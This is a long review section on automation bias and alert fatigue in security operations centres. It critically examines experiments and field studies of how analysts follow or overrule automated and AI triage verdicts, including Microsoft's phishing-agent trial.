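In *SAIBERSOC*, Rosso, Campobasso and colleagues (2020) kept the attacks the same and varied the irrelevant alerts around them. For 50 minutes, 124 master's students working in pairs used the tools of a real university SOC to monitor recorded network traffic containing two inserted attacks. One imitated Mirai, malware that takes over devices by guessing their passwords, and set off several high-priority alerts. The other exploited a flaw in mail server software and set off only one. About half the pairs worked with the default detection rules. For the others, the researchers switched off 14% of the active rules, which covered matters such as chat programs and were irrelevant to both attacks.

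With fewer rules, the odds that a pair reported the quiet attack were about three times as high (odds ratio 3.04, p = 0.03). The odds of reporting the noisy attack did not clearly differ (odds ratio 1.38, p = 0.36). These results are consistent with clutter mainly hiding attacks that leave a single trace. The experiment is closer to real triage than Layman and Roden's because students could leave alerts unread, while Layman and Roden's participants had to go through all 50. However, the result rests on one quiet attack, and Rosso and colleagues designed the experiment to check whether their method could detect a small change in a SOC's set-up, not to measure how much harm clutter does.

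### Following an aid that is usually right

Research on automation bias began with a simulated flight task. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had people perform the task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives detailed results for what appears to be the same experiment.

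In one experiment, eighty students kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a point on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red. Half of them had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. Of the 100 events in a little over an hour, the aid handled 88 correctly, missed six that needed a response, and gave a wrong instruction on six. Students with the aid knew that it could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

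When the aid stayed silent, people who had it made omission errors, missing an average of 2.44 of the six events (41%). People who had never had an aid missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). People with the aid made commission errors even more often, following 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%) even though the correct reading was on the same screen. Almost a quarter followed all six.

The aid still improved performance overall, raising the average number of correct responses. The figure for wrong instructions without the aid follows by subtraction.

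| | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Aid correct (88 events) | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid silent (6 events) | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid wrong (6 events) | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The abstract of the 1999 paper says that people without automation outperformed those with it, but in these figures that is true only for events where the aid failed. People with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses when it was right and about 6 fewer when it failed. The aid therefore does harm overall if an error it causes is more than 1.8 times as harmful as an error it prevents. This could easily be the case in a SOC, because the events a tool fails to flag may include attacks designed to get past it.

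The aid notified participants of 94% of events, but they thought the figure was about 81%. They probably followed it anyway to save effort, because they also had the joystick task to do. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the monitoring made more errors of both kinds.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick then tested whether a second person would help by comparing 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. The pairs made just as many errors. Adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions made no difference either. Training people about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. A plausible reason is that an instruction from the aid reminds people of the training, and they get no such reminder when the aid is silent.

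Mosier, Skitka and Heers had professional pilots fly simulated flights in which they could make both kinds of error. Telling pilots that they would be accountable for their performance had no significant effect. The researchers found only afterwards that pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, and this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable. Some pilots also remembered seeing expected cues that had not been there. An analyst's later account of why a verdict looked right may be unreliable in the same way.

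In their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that both complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices, and that attention is central to both. Complacency appears when other tasks compete with the monitoring, as the joystick task did, and practice does not eliminate it. They also concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The experiment with pairs supports this for omission errors, but it also shows that training can reduce commission errors.

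Their emphasis on attention affects what the problem should be called. Alberdi and colleagues warned in 2009 that calling such errors "over-reliance" can misidentify their cause and so lead to the wrong remedy. For example, training in scepticism would help an analyst who missed an unflagged attack because they trusted the tool too much, but not one who missed it because they were reading another alert at the time.

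### Compliance and reliance

People can ignore one machine's alarms and follow another's advice because the two responses are partly separate. In *Effects of Warning Validity and Proximity on Responses to Warnings* (2001), Meyer distinguished compliance, which means acting when the machine gives a warning, from reliance, which means relaxing when it is silent or gives the all-clear. An analyst with alert fatigue complies too little. An analyst who makes a commission error complies too much, and one who makes an omission error relies too much on the machine.

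False alarms weaken compliance. In experiments that Layman and Roden cite, operators who heard that an alarm was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time obeyed it about that often. If operators can't check the alarm and both kinds of error matter equally, always obeying an alarm that is right 75% of the time makes them right 75% of the time. Obeying three alarms in four at random makes them right only 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time. For an alarm that is right 25% of the time, the best policy is never to obey. Layman and Roden cite other experiments in which operators without the information to check an alarm moved towards obeying all alarms or none. A SOC analyst who closes every alert from a rule that is nearly always wrong is doing the same, and will usually be right.

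Missed events weaken reliance, but only if people learn about them. Analysts see false alarms all day but may never learn of an attack that the tool wrongly closed. Their compliance with a noisy rule can therefore keep falling without any drop in their reliance on the tool's all-clears. Both effects could keep an analyst from opening the alert for the clerk's 03:12 login, since the analyst no longer takes the password-spraying rule seriously and trusts the AI's "harmless" label.

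In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007), Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested whether compliance (responding when an alarm sounds) is separate from reliance (trusting the aid when it is silent). Thirty-two students did a tracking task while an automated aid helped them monitor a system. For some the aid tended to raise false alarms, and for others it tended to miss failures. Misses appeared to weaken only reliance, but false alarms weakened both and hurt overall performance more than misses did. Frequent false alarms apparently make an aid seem unreliable in general, so people stop trusting its silence too.

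If the same tool raises the false alarms and gives the all-clears, the false alarms should make analysts more suspicious of both. Low compliance and high reliance can therefore coexist more easily when a noisy detection tool feeds a separate AI agent with a good record, as long as the analyst thinks of them as two machines. Many SOCs have this arrangement, but vendors increasingly combine detection and triage in one product with one name on the screen. It is unclear whether distrust of the alerts then spreads to the verdicts, because none of these experiments gave the same person both a noisy alarm and a mostly reliable adviser.

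### Recent experiments with AI advice

The experiment in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences* (Malamas and Koutras, 2026) most closely resembles work with a modern dashboard. Participants triaged a sequence of alerts using an AI tool's recommendations, some of which were deliberately misleading. Malamas and Koutras report that one group came to accept the recommendations faster and with less checking. People who saw a wrong recommendation early tended to stay sceptical, even after the tool improved. Participants also accepted recommendations more readily when the wording was assertive than when it was hedged.

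These are reasonable hypotheses, but the paper gives no sample size, effect sizes or statistical tests. The finding about early errors comes from comparing people who met an early error with people who did not, yet Malamas and Koutras write that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order. Everyone would therefore have met the same errors, so the two groups must have differed in some other way, perhaps in whether they noticed the errors. Faster acceptance also may not mean growing trust, since people speed up at most tasks as they learn them. Decisions also became quicker during the session in Layman and Roden's experiment, which had no AI adviser.

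The trade press reported a stronger conclusion from a second experiment than its data support. Help Net Security's *LLMs can boost cybersecurity decisions, but not for everyone* (2025) reported that people using a language model sometimes followed its wrong suggestions on harder tasks. Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025) describe the experiment in *LLMs in Cybersecurity*. They gave six tasks of rising difficulty to two focus groups of master's students with a background in security. One group of 11 worked unaided, and the other group of 10 could use any language model.

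The model seems to have helped with the easy tasks. One legitimate email was recognised as harmless by 88% of the students with a model, but only 18% of those without one. The advantage was less consistent on the hardest tasks. When matching defences to threats, students with a model often chose redundancy (spare copies of systems) against stealthy long-term intrusions, where it does little good. Their results were also uneven on a question whose expected answer was sharing threat intelligence with other organisations.

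Pekaric and colleagues suggest that fluent but wrong output misled these students. But they don't report what the models advised, and some students chose not to use a model on some tasks, so a wrong answer could have come from the model, from a student who ignored good advice, or from a student who never asked. Some of the expected answers are also debatable. In the password task, for instance, students had to rank one of two random-looking 12-character strings above the other.

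They also found that students with higher scores for psychological resilience benefited more from the model, with a correlation of 0.86 between resilience and accuracy. The correlation comes from ten people whose resilience scores had a standard deviation of only 0.88 on a scale from 6 to 30, so it depends on tiny differences in their questionnaire answers.

To show that advice misled somebody, a researcher needs to know what the person would have answered without it. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) sets out a way to do this with data in which people answer, see the AI's advice and then answer again. Among the cases where the advice was wrong, let B⁻ be the share a person got right at first and CP⁻ the share right after the advice. The change is

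Δ⁻ = CP⁻ − B⁻.

Someone who was right on 6 of 10 such cases before seeing the AI's advice and on 4 afterwards has a Δ⁻ of −0.2. A reader who saw only the final answers might blame the AI for all six errors, although there were already four before the advice. Skitka and colleagues solved this problem with a comparison group that had no aid, so their old experiment is better evidence of automation bias than either of these new ones. The two-answer method also has a weakness when applied to SOCs, because dashboards usually show the verdict first, and people who have already committed to an answer may treat advice differently.

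### How far the results carry over to a SOC

Using students matters less than one might expect for the direction of these effects, because front-line triage often falls to novices, as Layman and Roden point out, and professional pilots made the same kinds of error as undergraduates. The size of the effects may differ for working analysts, however. Layman and Roden cite an experiment by Ben-Asher and Gonzalez (2015) in which knowledge of the particular network improved decisions more than general expertise did, and students lack that knowledge. An analyst who knows that the clerk's company has a branch office abroad can recognise a wrong verdict that would fool these participants.

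The short sessions are a more serious limit. Layman and Roden's participants worked for about a quarter of an hour and Rosso and colleagues' for 50 minutes, while alert fatigue comes from long exposure. These experiments show how a large share of false alarms or a crowded queue affects people who are still fresh, but not how it affects them after six months. Motivation also differs, because Rosso and colleagues told their students that there was at least one attack and gave course credit for finding it. On most shifts, analysts have no assurance that there is an attack to find.

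The aids also failed far more often than a good triage tool would. The aid in Skitka's experiment failed on 12 of 100 events, so participants had repeated chances to learn that it was fallible, yet they still followed most of its wrong instructions. With a tool that errs once in 1,000 alerts, an analyst would get much less practice at catching errors and might miss a larger share of them, but trusting the tool would also be far more reasonable. The experiments don't show how these two effects would balance.

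Realistic attack rates are almost impossible to reproduce in a laboratory. In the centre that Yang and colleagues studied, about one alert in 10,000 was a true attack. At that rate, Layman and Roden would have had to show each participant 70,000 alerts to include seven true alarms. Their high group averaged 21 seconds per alert, and at that pace each participant would have needed more than 400 hours.

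## Trials of AI triage assistants with professional analysts

Microsoft has run several randomised trials of its AI security tools with working professionals. In an early one, reported in *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security Whitepaper* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024), 147 security professionals investigated two simulated attacks, half of them with access to Copilot, a language-model assistant. Those with Copilot were 7% more accurate and, when accuracy was held equal, about 23% faster. In a parallel trial with 149 novices, those with Copilot were 35% more accurate.

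These trials were poorly suited to detecting automation bias. A language model graded the written summaries by counting how many of 15 key facts they contained, and it was not instructed to look for unsupported claims. Analysts therefore lost no marks for pasting in details that Copilot had invented. Users also judged the tool's value poorly. Novices thought Copilot had saved them 38 minutes, but the control group took only 5 minutes longer, partly because many of its members gave up.

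In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators*, Bono and Xu (2024) found gains in speed and accuracy among 181 participants, but these people manage accounts and devices rather than triage alerts. In *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity*, Bono, Grana and Xu (2024) used records from live centres, but those centres had chosen whether to adopt Copilot, so other differences between them could explain the results.

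### The phishing trial

Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, went further and planted errors in the AI's output. The trial tested Microsoft's agent for emails that employees report as suspicious. Bono, who works at Microsoft, recruited 167 outside security analysts, each of whom judged 25 emails malicious or harmless from screenshots, source text, lists of links and copies of attachments. Bono assigned them at random to three groups:

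- The control group (52 people) saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- The informed group (56) saw the emails that the agent called malicious first, along with its verdict on each email and a short justification.
- The blind group (59) saw the emails in the same order as the informed group, but Bono did not tell them that an AI had sorted the queue.

The emails came from a set of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, of which 11 were malicious. The agent had classified all 93 correctly, so Bono had to make up errors. To make the agent appear to miss a malicious email, Bono changed its verdict to "harmless" and attached the agent's justification for a similar email that really was harmless. For example, a fake Microsoft 365 message got the explanation written for a real one.

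Each queue held four malicious and 19 harmless emails with correct verdicts, one harmless email that the agent supposedly called malicious, and one malicious email that it supposedly called harmless. This gave the agent 80% precision and 80% recall, which Bono says is close to what Microsoft measures on large samples. Bono told the informed group that about 80% of "malicious" verdicts and about 95% of "harmless" ones were correct. Pay depended on speed and on a score that gave four points for each malicious email identified and one for each harmless email cleared.

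### Where the gain in speed comes from

Bono reports that analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. This figure is calculated for a workflow in which the agent closes every email it classifies as harmless and analysts read only the rest. In the trial, every analyst triaged all 25 emails. The calculated figure depends on how often the agent errs and how many of the reported emails are malicious.

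| Share of emails that are malicious | Agent makes no errors | Agent has 80% precision and recall |
|---|---|---|
| About 12%, as in the 93 emails | 6.5 times | 5.0 times |
| 20%, as in the trial | 4.0 times | 3.1 times |

The headline figure is based on a perfect agent. An agent with 80% recall has about a 9% chance of catching all 11 malicious emails in a sample like Bono's, so 5.0 is a better estimate for Microsoft's own mail.

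Bono attributes 83% of the 6.5-fold gain to auto-closing and 17% to the verdicts and explanations, based on the same calculation for the blind group. The paper's introduction attributes the 83% to the agent's ability to prioritise the queue, but the time is saved by leaving most emails unread, since sorting saves no reading time when an analyst reads every email.

The measure also ignores attacks that the agent misses. For analysts with the agent, Bono defines productivity as

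π × α / T,

where π is the agent's precision, α is the share of correctly flagged attacks that analysts confirm, and T is the average time they spend on a flagged email. The agent's recall appears nowhere in it. An agent that flagged a handful of attacks and closed hundreds of others would score just as well, provided that its precision and the analysts' handling of flagged emails stayed the same.

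Microsoft dropped the reference to time in its marketing. Its launch announcement, *Microsoft Ignite 2025* (Pinkston, 2025), lists "Identified 6.5X more malicious alerts" among the early results. Such an increase would be impossible on these emails, since the control group already caught 79% of the malicious ones.

Bono measured protection separately. If the agent makes no errors and closes the harmless emails, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rises by 77%. Much of this rise is automatic, because analysts never see the harmless emails and so cannot misjudge them. With an agent that is 80% accurate, F1 still rises by 48%, but recall is 70%, compared with 79% for the control group. After adjusting for analysts' experience, Bono estimates the difference in recall at 4 percentage points, which is not statistically significant. Bono concludes that the productivity gains do not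 reduce protection.

The trial is too small to support that conclusion. The reported p-value of 0.497 implies a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 16 points to a gain of about 8, while the paper's example of an acceptable change was 3 points either way. The adjustment is also puzzlingly large. It narrows the gap by five points, but only about one of those would be explained by the informed group having fewer newcomers, who had higher recall.

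### When the AI was wrong

The planted errors show how much the verdicts influenced analysts. The table gives the share of each kind of email that analysts misjudged.

| Email | Number per analyst | Control group wrong | Informed group wrong | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, agent right | 4 | 18% | 12% | 0.367 |
| Harmless, agent right | 19 | 35% | 14% | 0.009 |
| Harmless, agent says malicious | 1 | 48% | 54% | 0.568 |
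| Malicious, agent says harmless | 1 | 17% | 46% | 0.001 |

When the agent classified a malicious email as harmless, 46% of the informed group missed it, compared with 17% of the controls. These are omission errors, like those Skitka and colleagues found in their flight task. Each analyst had only one such email, so the percentages represent about 26 of 56 analysts and 9 of 52. The difference of 29 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 12 to 46, so the effect is very likely real but its size is uncertain.

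Wrong "malicious" verdicts had no clear effect. Bono concludes that analysts were not rubber-stamping them, but the confidence interval runs from about −13 to +25 points, so the trial can't rule out a substantial effect. Records from a working centre offer some support for Bono's conclusion. In all seven outright disagreements reported in *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), an analyst overruled a "malicious" verdict.

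Bono's other evidence against rubber-stamping is that the informed group spent 53% longer on each malicious email than the controls, 2.8 minutes compared with 1.9. Bono labels these times as seconds, but they add up to the reported times for the whole queue, 50.5 and 56.9, only if all of them are in minutes. The extra time may not reflect closer checking, because four of the informed group's five malicious emails were among the first five in the queue, when people were still learning the task, while the controls saw theirs at random points.

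The blind group's results suggest that the order of the emails mattered. That group saw no verdicts but had the same emails at the front. If it had dealt with malicious emails as quickly as the controls did, it would have had to catch only about 42% of them to produce Bono's productivity figures. More likely, it also worked slowly at the start.

The order of the emails could also explain some of the missed attacks. After the fifth email, only one in 20 was malicious for the informed group, compared with one in five throughout for the controls, and people miss more attacks when attacks are rare. The blind group's error rates would show how much this mattered, because that group faced equally rare attacks without seeing the verdicts. Bono lists a comparison with the blind group among the trial's main measurements but doesn't report the group's error rates on any type of email in the results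 or the appendix. The 29 points therefore combine the effect of seeing verdicts with the effect of the order.

The results suggest that, for emails the agent called harmless, the informed analysts were almost as good as the controls at telling malicious emails from harmless ones, but needed much stronger evidence before calling an email malicious. Their d′, a measure from signal detection theory of how well people tell two things apart, was about 1.2, compared with 1.3 for the controls. They therefore made fewer errors on harmless emails than the controls (14% compared with 35%) but missed more malicious ones (46% compared with 17%).

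People may have deferred mainly to "harmless" verdicts to save effort, but the informed group may also have done so because Bono had told them that these verdicts were more reliable. The planted false alarms were also harder to judge than the other harmless emails. The controls, who saw no verdicts, misjudged 48% of the planted false alarms and 35% of the others.

Bono excluded 13 people for scoring below 40%: three from the informed group, six from the blind group and four from the control group. Excluding people for poor results can distort a comparison between groups, but it can't have removed anyone who accepted all the agent's verdicts, because they would have scored 23 out of 25.

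### Whether following the agent paid

The trial's scoring gives one way to weigh the attacks that the informed group missed against the harmless emails it cleared. For the 20 emails that the agent called harmless, the average scores were

informed group: 19 × 0.86 + 4 × 0.54 = 18.5 points,

control group: 19 × 0.65 + 4 × 0.83 = 15.7 points.

Deferring to the AI raised the informed group's score overall. The group gained about 4 points by clearing more harmless emails and lost about 1.2 by missing more attacks. An analyst who accepted all 20 verdicts without reading anything would have scored 19, so by the trial's scoring the informed group deferred slightly too little.

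The best policy changes if missing an attack does more harm. Suppose that catching an attack is worth w times as much as clearing a harmless email. The informed group then scores 16.34 + 0.54w, the control group scores 12.35 + 0.83w, and automatically accepting every "harmless" verdict scores 19 whatever the value of w. Leaving aside reading time, automatic acceptance was therefore best if w was below about 4.9, reading the emails with the agent's verdicts visible was best if w was between about 4.9 and 13.8, and reading them without verdicts was best if w was higher.

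These thresholds are rough. Given the uncertainty in the 29-point difference alone, the upper threshold could be anywhere from about 9 to over 30. Both thresholds also rise when attacks are rarer. At the 12% malicious rate in Microsoft's sample, about one in every 37 emails that an agent with 80% precision and recall called harmless would be malicious. If analysts made errors at the same rates as in the trial, the thresholds would be about 9 and 26.

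Bono chose the 4-to-1 weighting because missed attacks do much more harm than false alarms, but gives no evidence for that ratio. A phishing email that gives an intruder control of a payroll account could easily do more than 26 times the harm of a few wasted minutes. Most phishing emails do far less harm, because nobody clicks on them or another defence blocks the login.

### Whether the agent should close emails unread

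Bono argues that analysts' deference supports auto-closing emails with "harmless" verdicts. If analysts mostly agree with those verdicts anyway, asking them to read the emails takes a lot of time and adds little protection.

The informed analysts still caught 54% of the planted misses. They caught about 81% of all the malicious emails when they read the whole queue, and would have caught about 70% if the agent had closed the emails it called harmless. The paper does not report this 11-point loss because Bono compares auto-closing with the control group, not with informed analysts who read everything.

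Catching those extra attacks took a lot of work. The informed group spent about 1.8 minutes on each harmless email, so reading 20 emails took about 36 minutes and caught 0.54 attacks on average. That is over an hour per attack, along with about five harmless emails wrongly called malicious. Each catch would take longer at the malicious rate in Microsoft's sample. Of 1,000 reported emails, the agent would call about 882 harmless, including 24 attacks. Reading all 882 would take more than 26 hours and catch about 13 of the 24, or one every two hours, if analysts stayed as alert as they were in the trial.

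Two hours of an analyst's time may be worth spending to stop an account takeover, but not if the analyst could catch several other attacks in that time. A centre with a long queue of more promising alerts has a good case for auto-closing. The case is weaker where analysts have time to spare or the email went to someone who can authorise large payments.

The planted misses probably make human review look more effective than it would be in practice. Bono made them from emails that the agent had judged correctly, and the control group found them no harder than other malicious emails. Attacks that actually fool the agent are likely to be subtler and to fool more people.

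However, the controls caught 83% of the planted misses, while the informed group caught 54%. If seeing the verdict caused that difference, centres could have analysts read closed emails with the verdict hidden, instead of leaving them unread. Analysts would then wrongly flag many more harmless emails, so this makes more sense for a small sample of closed emails than for all of them.

Auto-closed attacks would also be hard to notice. Microsoft lists daily activity, average triage time and use of computing capacity among the measures on the agent's performance page, but none of these shows recall. Microsoft also cites controlled evaluations of the phishing agent when introducing the version that handles identity and cloud alerts. Bono's trial tested only emails. Password-spraying alerts require different evidence, such as sign-in history, and the error rate for them may differ.

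The trial's tasks were also simpler than live triage. Microsoft says that checking a reported email by hand can take up to 30 minutes, but the control group averaged about two minutes. They had all the material in one folder, could not go back to change an answer, and had no colleagues or other systems to consult. Longer checks would increase the time saved by auto-closing, and might also make analysts more willing to accept a verdict they are shown.

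### The Cloud Security Alliance study

In *Beyond the Hype* (2025), the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, tested an AI agent from the vendor Dropzone AI on longer investigations. It randomly assigned 148 people with SOC or incident-response experience to investigate two simulated alerts with either the agent or conventional tools. One alert was about access to a cloud storage folder, and the other was about failed logins that suggested an attacker was trying stolen passwords.

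Dropzone AI's *What 148 SOC Analysts Actually Think About AI SOC Agents* gives average times of 58 minutes with the agent and 105 without it for the first alert, and 30 and 78 minutes for the second. It also says Dropzone AI commissioned the study, though the company calls it "independent" elsewhere. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) says its own researchers analysed the data and that Dropzone AI had no influence on the content.

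Published accounts differ on accuracy, the share of people who correctly judged whether an alert needed further action. The Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025) gives 97% with AI and 68% without for the first alert, and 85% and 63% for the second. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives the same figures for the AI group but 86% and 81% for the manual group, which reduces the gains from 29 and 22 percentage points to 11 and 4. The lower figures for the manual group are more likely to be right because they match the gains of 22% to 29% that the Alliance advertises, although its press release gives 22% for the first alert and 29% for the second.

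The study does not seem to have tested what happens when the AI is wrong. Neither the Alliance's blog post nor its press release mentions a wrong answer from the agent, and the report, as quoted by Virtualization Review, focused on cases where people must "validate a malicious finding". Both alerts had already passed initial triage. Analysts therefore probably never saw an attack that the agent had called harmless, the situation that caused the most trouble in Microsoft's trial. On the second alert, 15% of the AI group still gave a wrong answer, but the published figures don't show whether they had followed bad advice or rejected good advice.

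Virtualization Review takes the participants' confidence as a sign that they did not rely on the tool too much. But both groups rated their confidence between 3.6 and 3.7 out of 4, even though the manual group made many more errors. The ratings are therefore a poor guide to whether an analyst's judgement is sound, and would be unlikely to reveal trust in a wrong verdict from the tool.

The Alliance also presents the study as evidence that AI reduces fatigue. It scored each investigation against seven expected steps, and the score fell from the first alert to the second by 29% in the manual group and 16% in the AI group. However, the second alert may have been harder to document fully. The manual group had also worked for an average of 105 minutes before starting it, compared with 58 minutes for the AI group. A tool that shortens the work may well leave people fresher, but two alerts in one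 sitting can't show whether analysts would still check the agent's conclusions carefully after months of using it.

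## What studies inside working security operations centres have observed

Researchers who observe a working SOC can see habits that take months to form and the messy records that simulated tasks leave out. But they rarely know whether every alert was a real threat, and they seldom have a comparison group doing the same work under different conditions. They can therefore describe what analysts do much better than they can measure how often analysts make mistakes or explain why.

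### What real alerts consist of

Yang and colleagues worked with the nine-person SOC of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois. They sorted 14.4 million network alerts, from December 2020 to July 2022, by cause. Many people call every alert without a successful attack behind it a false alarm, but Yang and colleagues distinguish three kinds:

- A false alarm in the strict sense is a mistake by the detector, which takes harmless activity for an attack.
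- A harmless trigger (a "benign trigger" in the paper) is activity that the rule matched correctly but that has a legitimate explanation.
- A failed attack attempt comes from a real attacker who did not get in or do any damage.

The password-spraying rule that flagged the clerk's login could produce all three kinds of alert. The alert would be a false alarm if a software fault made the rule count one person's thirty mistyped passwords as attempts on thirty accounts. It would be a harmless trigger if phones at the branch office were retrying old passwords. It would be a failed attempt if an attacker guessed the clerk's password but could not get past the approval request on the clerk's phone.

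Each alert needs a different response. An engineer can repair the faulty rule, but that won't help with the phones, because their logins look just like an attack to anyone who doesn't know about Friday's password change. After the failed attempt, the clerk needs a new password. A tool that can only label alerts "malicious" or "harmless" handles this badly, because most failed attempts are malicious but need no action from an analyst.

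| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attempt | 3,948,645 | 27.4% |
| Harmless trigger | 7,057,012 | 48.9% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.7% |

The table has no separate row for false alarms because Yang and colleagues could not distinguish them from the other unknowns. At most 24% of the alerts were therefore false alarms in the strict sense.

The truth about real alerts is also hard to establish. Even with two SOC analysts helping them go through the alert categories, the researchers could not explain almost a quarter of the alerts, some of which could be attacks that nobody noticed.

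The mix of alerts is specific to this centre and period. Penetration tests by outside security firms and failures in the logging software account for about three-quarters of the harmless triggers. Most of the alerts from the tests came in early 2022, when the firms were looking for a serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used software component. The logging failures were not security events, and without them harmless triggers would make up about 38% of the remaining alerts.

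One break-in produced 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts from successful attacks, all in under four hours, and two other attacks produced the remaining 13. Although the alerts average about two a day, analysts at this centre went months at a time without seeing a network alert from any attack now known to have succeeded.

In the large break-in, on 10 November 2021, an attacker connected at 03:42 to a database that was open to the internet and had an account with no password. The break-in itself set off no alert. The first alert came at 03:44, when the compromised machine began scanning 250 outside computers. An analyst recognised the attack and cut the machine off at 07:11. By then the machine had set off about 1,100 alerts, while an average machine on that network sets off about one every 29 hours.

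Yang and colleagues' data don't show whether the analyst ignored the alerts or had not yet seen them. Alert fatigue could explain the delay, since the centre received almost 17,000 other alerts that day. But these alerts came in the middle of the night, so the analyst may have found them waiting when they arrived. In the centre's incident records, which go back twenty years, more attacks began outside working hours than during them, but staff discovered most attacks during working hours.

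Of 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022, four set off no relevant network alert, so reducing noise would not have exposed them. Users reported two of these, and the centre learned of the other two through other people or tools.

### Correct decisions with the wrong reasons

In *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process* (2025), Kersten, Beelen and colleagues recorded analysts thinking aloud, whereas interviews depend on what analysts remember about the checks they skip. The participants were five interns with about three months' experience in a commercial SOC, who carried out 400 investigations. Real attacks were too rare to study, so the researchers replayed the traffic of ten attacks into the centre's sensors.

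The interns looked at what the affected machine had been doing in 97% of investigations. They looked for evidence about the attack itself in 58%, checked whether the rule was relevant in 53%, and considered related alerts in 48%. They often relied on memory for related alerts, remarking, for instance, that a certain alert "happens quite often". The median investigation took eight steps when the alert came from an attack and four when it did not.

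Stopping early can be sensible. For example, if a suspicious web address returns a "page not found" error, it may not matter who owns it. The percentages also leave out any checks interns made silently. But an intern who dismisses an alert because it is common will also dismiss an attack that resembles it.

In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) tested whether analysts know why their decisions are right. In April 2025, 12 full-time analysts at a SOC in the German-speaking region triaged six cases from their own centre, each several weeks old. They used their usual tools, without AI, and had 30 minutes for all six cases. For each case they decided whether the alarm was true or false and wrote down why.

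| Case | Answer in the paper's table | Correct decisions (of 12) | Valid explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled scan by the company's own scanner | False alarm | 12 | 8 |
| Developers' connections to the internet | False alarm | 11 | 1 |
| Infected machine contacting an attacker's server | True alarm | 9 | 5 |
| Windows connectivity check | False alarm | 9 | 2 |
| Repeated Wi-Fi transmissions | False alarm | 9 | 3 |
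| Malicious script, quarantined | True alarm | 10 | 4 |

The analysts got 60 of 72 decisions right, or 83%. Moosmann and colleagues count 22 valid explanations, although their case-by-case figures add up to 23. The 22 are 39% of the 57 explanations that accompanied a correct decision, and 31% of all 72 decisions. Moosmann and colleagues are also inconsistent about the connectivity check, which they call a true alarm in a footnote. If the footnote is right, only 75% of the decisions were correct.

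In one case, machines in the part of the network reserved for software developers connected to the internet, which set off four alerts. The company had a firewall rule that explicitly allowed this traffic, so the alarm was false. Eleven analysts said so, but only one gave the reason, writing "developer test". Another wrote "download Ubuntu", referring to a free operating system. The centre treats such downloads as true alarms because they can conceal malicious activity, so the same reasoning would lead that analyst to close an alert that needed investigation.

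This matters for any centre that expects a person to check an AI's verdicts. An analyst who recognises harmless alerts by their general look will be fooled by an attack that looks the same, and the AI may well be fooled too, so the analyst's agreement adds little protection. An analyst who doesn't know the real reason for an alert also can't judge the reason the AI gives. Suppose an AI had closed the developers' alerts with the explanation that somebody was downloading Ubuntu. The verdict would have been correct and at least one analyst would have found the explanation convincing, but nobody would have learned that the AI was using a rule that fails on the next malicious download.

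Some of the analysts' explanations repeated a tool's output. For the infected machine, some gave the name of the alert, "Suspected Botnet", or pasted text from the SIEM. For the script, some wrote that the security software had recognised it as malicious. These decisions were correct because the tools were correct, and nothing in the explanations would have helped the analysts notice if the tools had been wrong.

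However, the analysts had only five minutes per case, and Moosmann and colleagues acknowledge that the analysts may have understood the alarms but explained them poorly for lack of practice. Grading the explanations was also partly subjective. One of the three graders at first rejected even "developer test" as too vague. A stronger test would change the decisive fact, for instance by showing the same traffic from a machine outside the developers' network. Analysts who understood the case would then change their decision, even if they could not explain it well.

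Neither experience nor confidence reliably predicted who could explain a decision. One analyst with more than ten years in IT gave some of the weakest reasons, while another who rated their own SOC skills as low gave several good ones. The best performers compared several log fields and looked machines up in the company's asset database. Many participants complained of missing information, but nearly all of what they wanted was in the logs or that database. The study included only 12 people from one centre, so these observations describe those individuals more than analysts in general.

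### What analysts ask a language model

Analysts who can consult an AI whenever they like seem to want help understanding more than help making decisions. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts worked at eSentire, a company that monitors other organisations' systems, and had volunteered to try the tool.

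Analysts asked most often about computer commands (31% of queries), typically what a command found in a log would do. Another 22% of queries were for help with writing, such as rewording an incident description, and 11% were about code. Only about 4% were requests for a judgement, such as whether something was malicious. Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts prefer evidence and context to recommendations and kept the decisions for themselves.

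The first part of that conclusion may largely reflect the tool's limits. GPT-4 ran in a separate browser window with no access to the internet or the SOC's systems, and company policy barred analysts from giving it confidential data. It could explain a command but not check whether the clerk had ever signed in from abroad. Analysts therefore had little reason to ask it for a verdict, even if they might have wanted one from a better tool.

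The second part is hard to establish from the queries alone. When an analyst asked what a command did, GPT-4 often also inferred its purpose and pointed out suspicious behaviour, so the analyst could receive something close to a verdict without asking for one. Singh and colleagues did not systematically analyse the answers, and had no record of whether the analysts' decisions were right or followed the model's suggestions.

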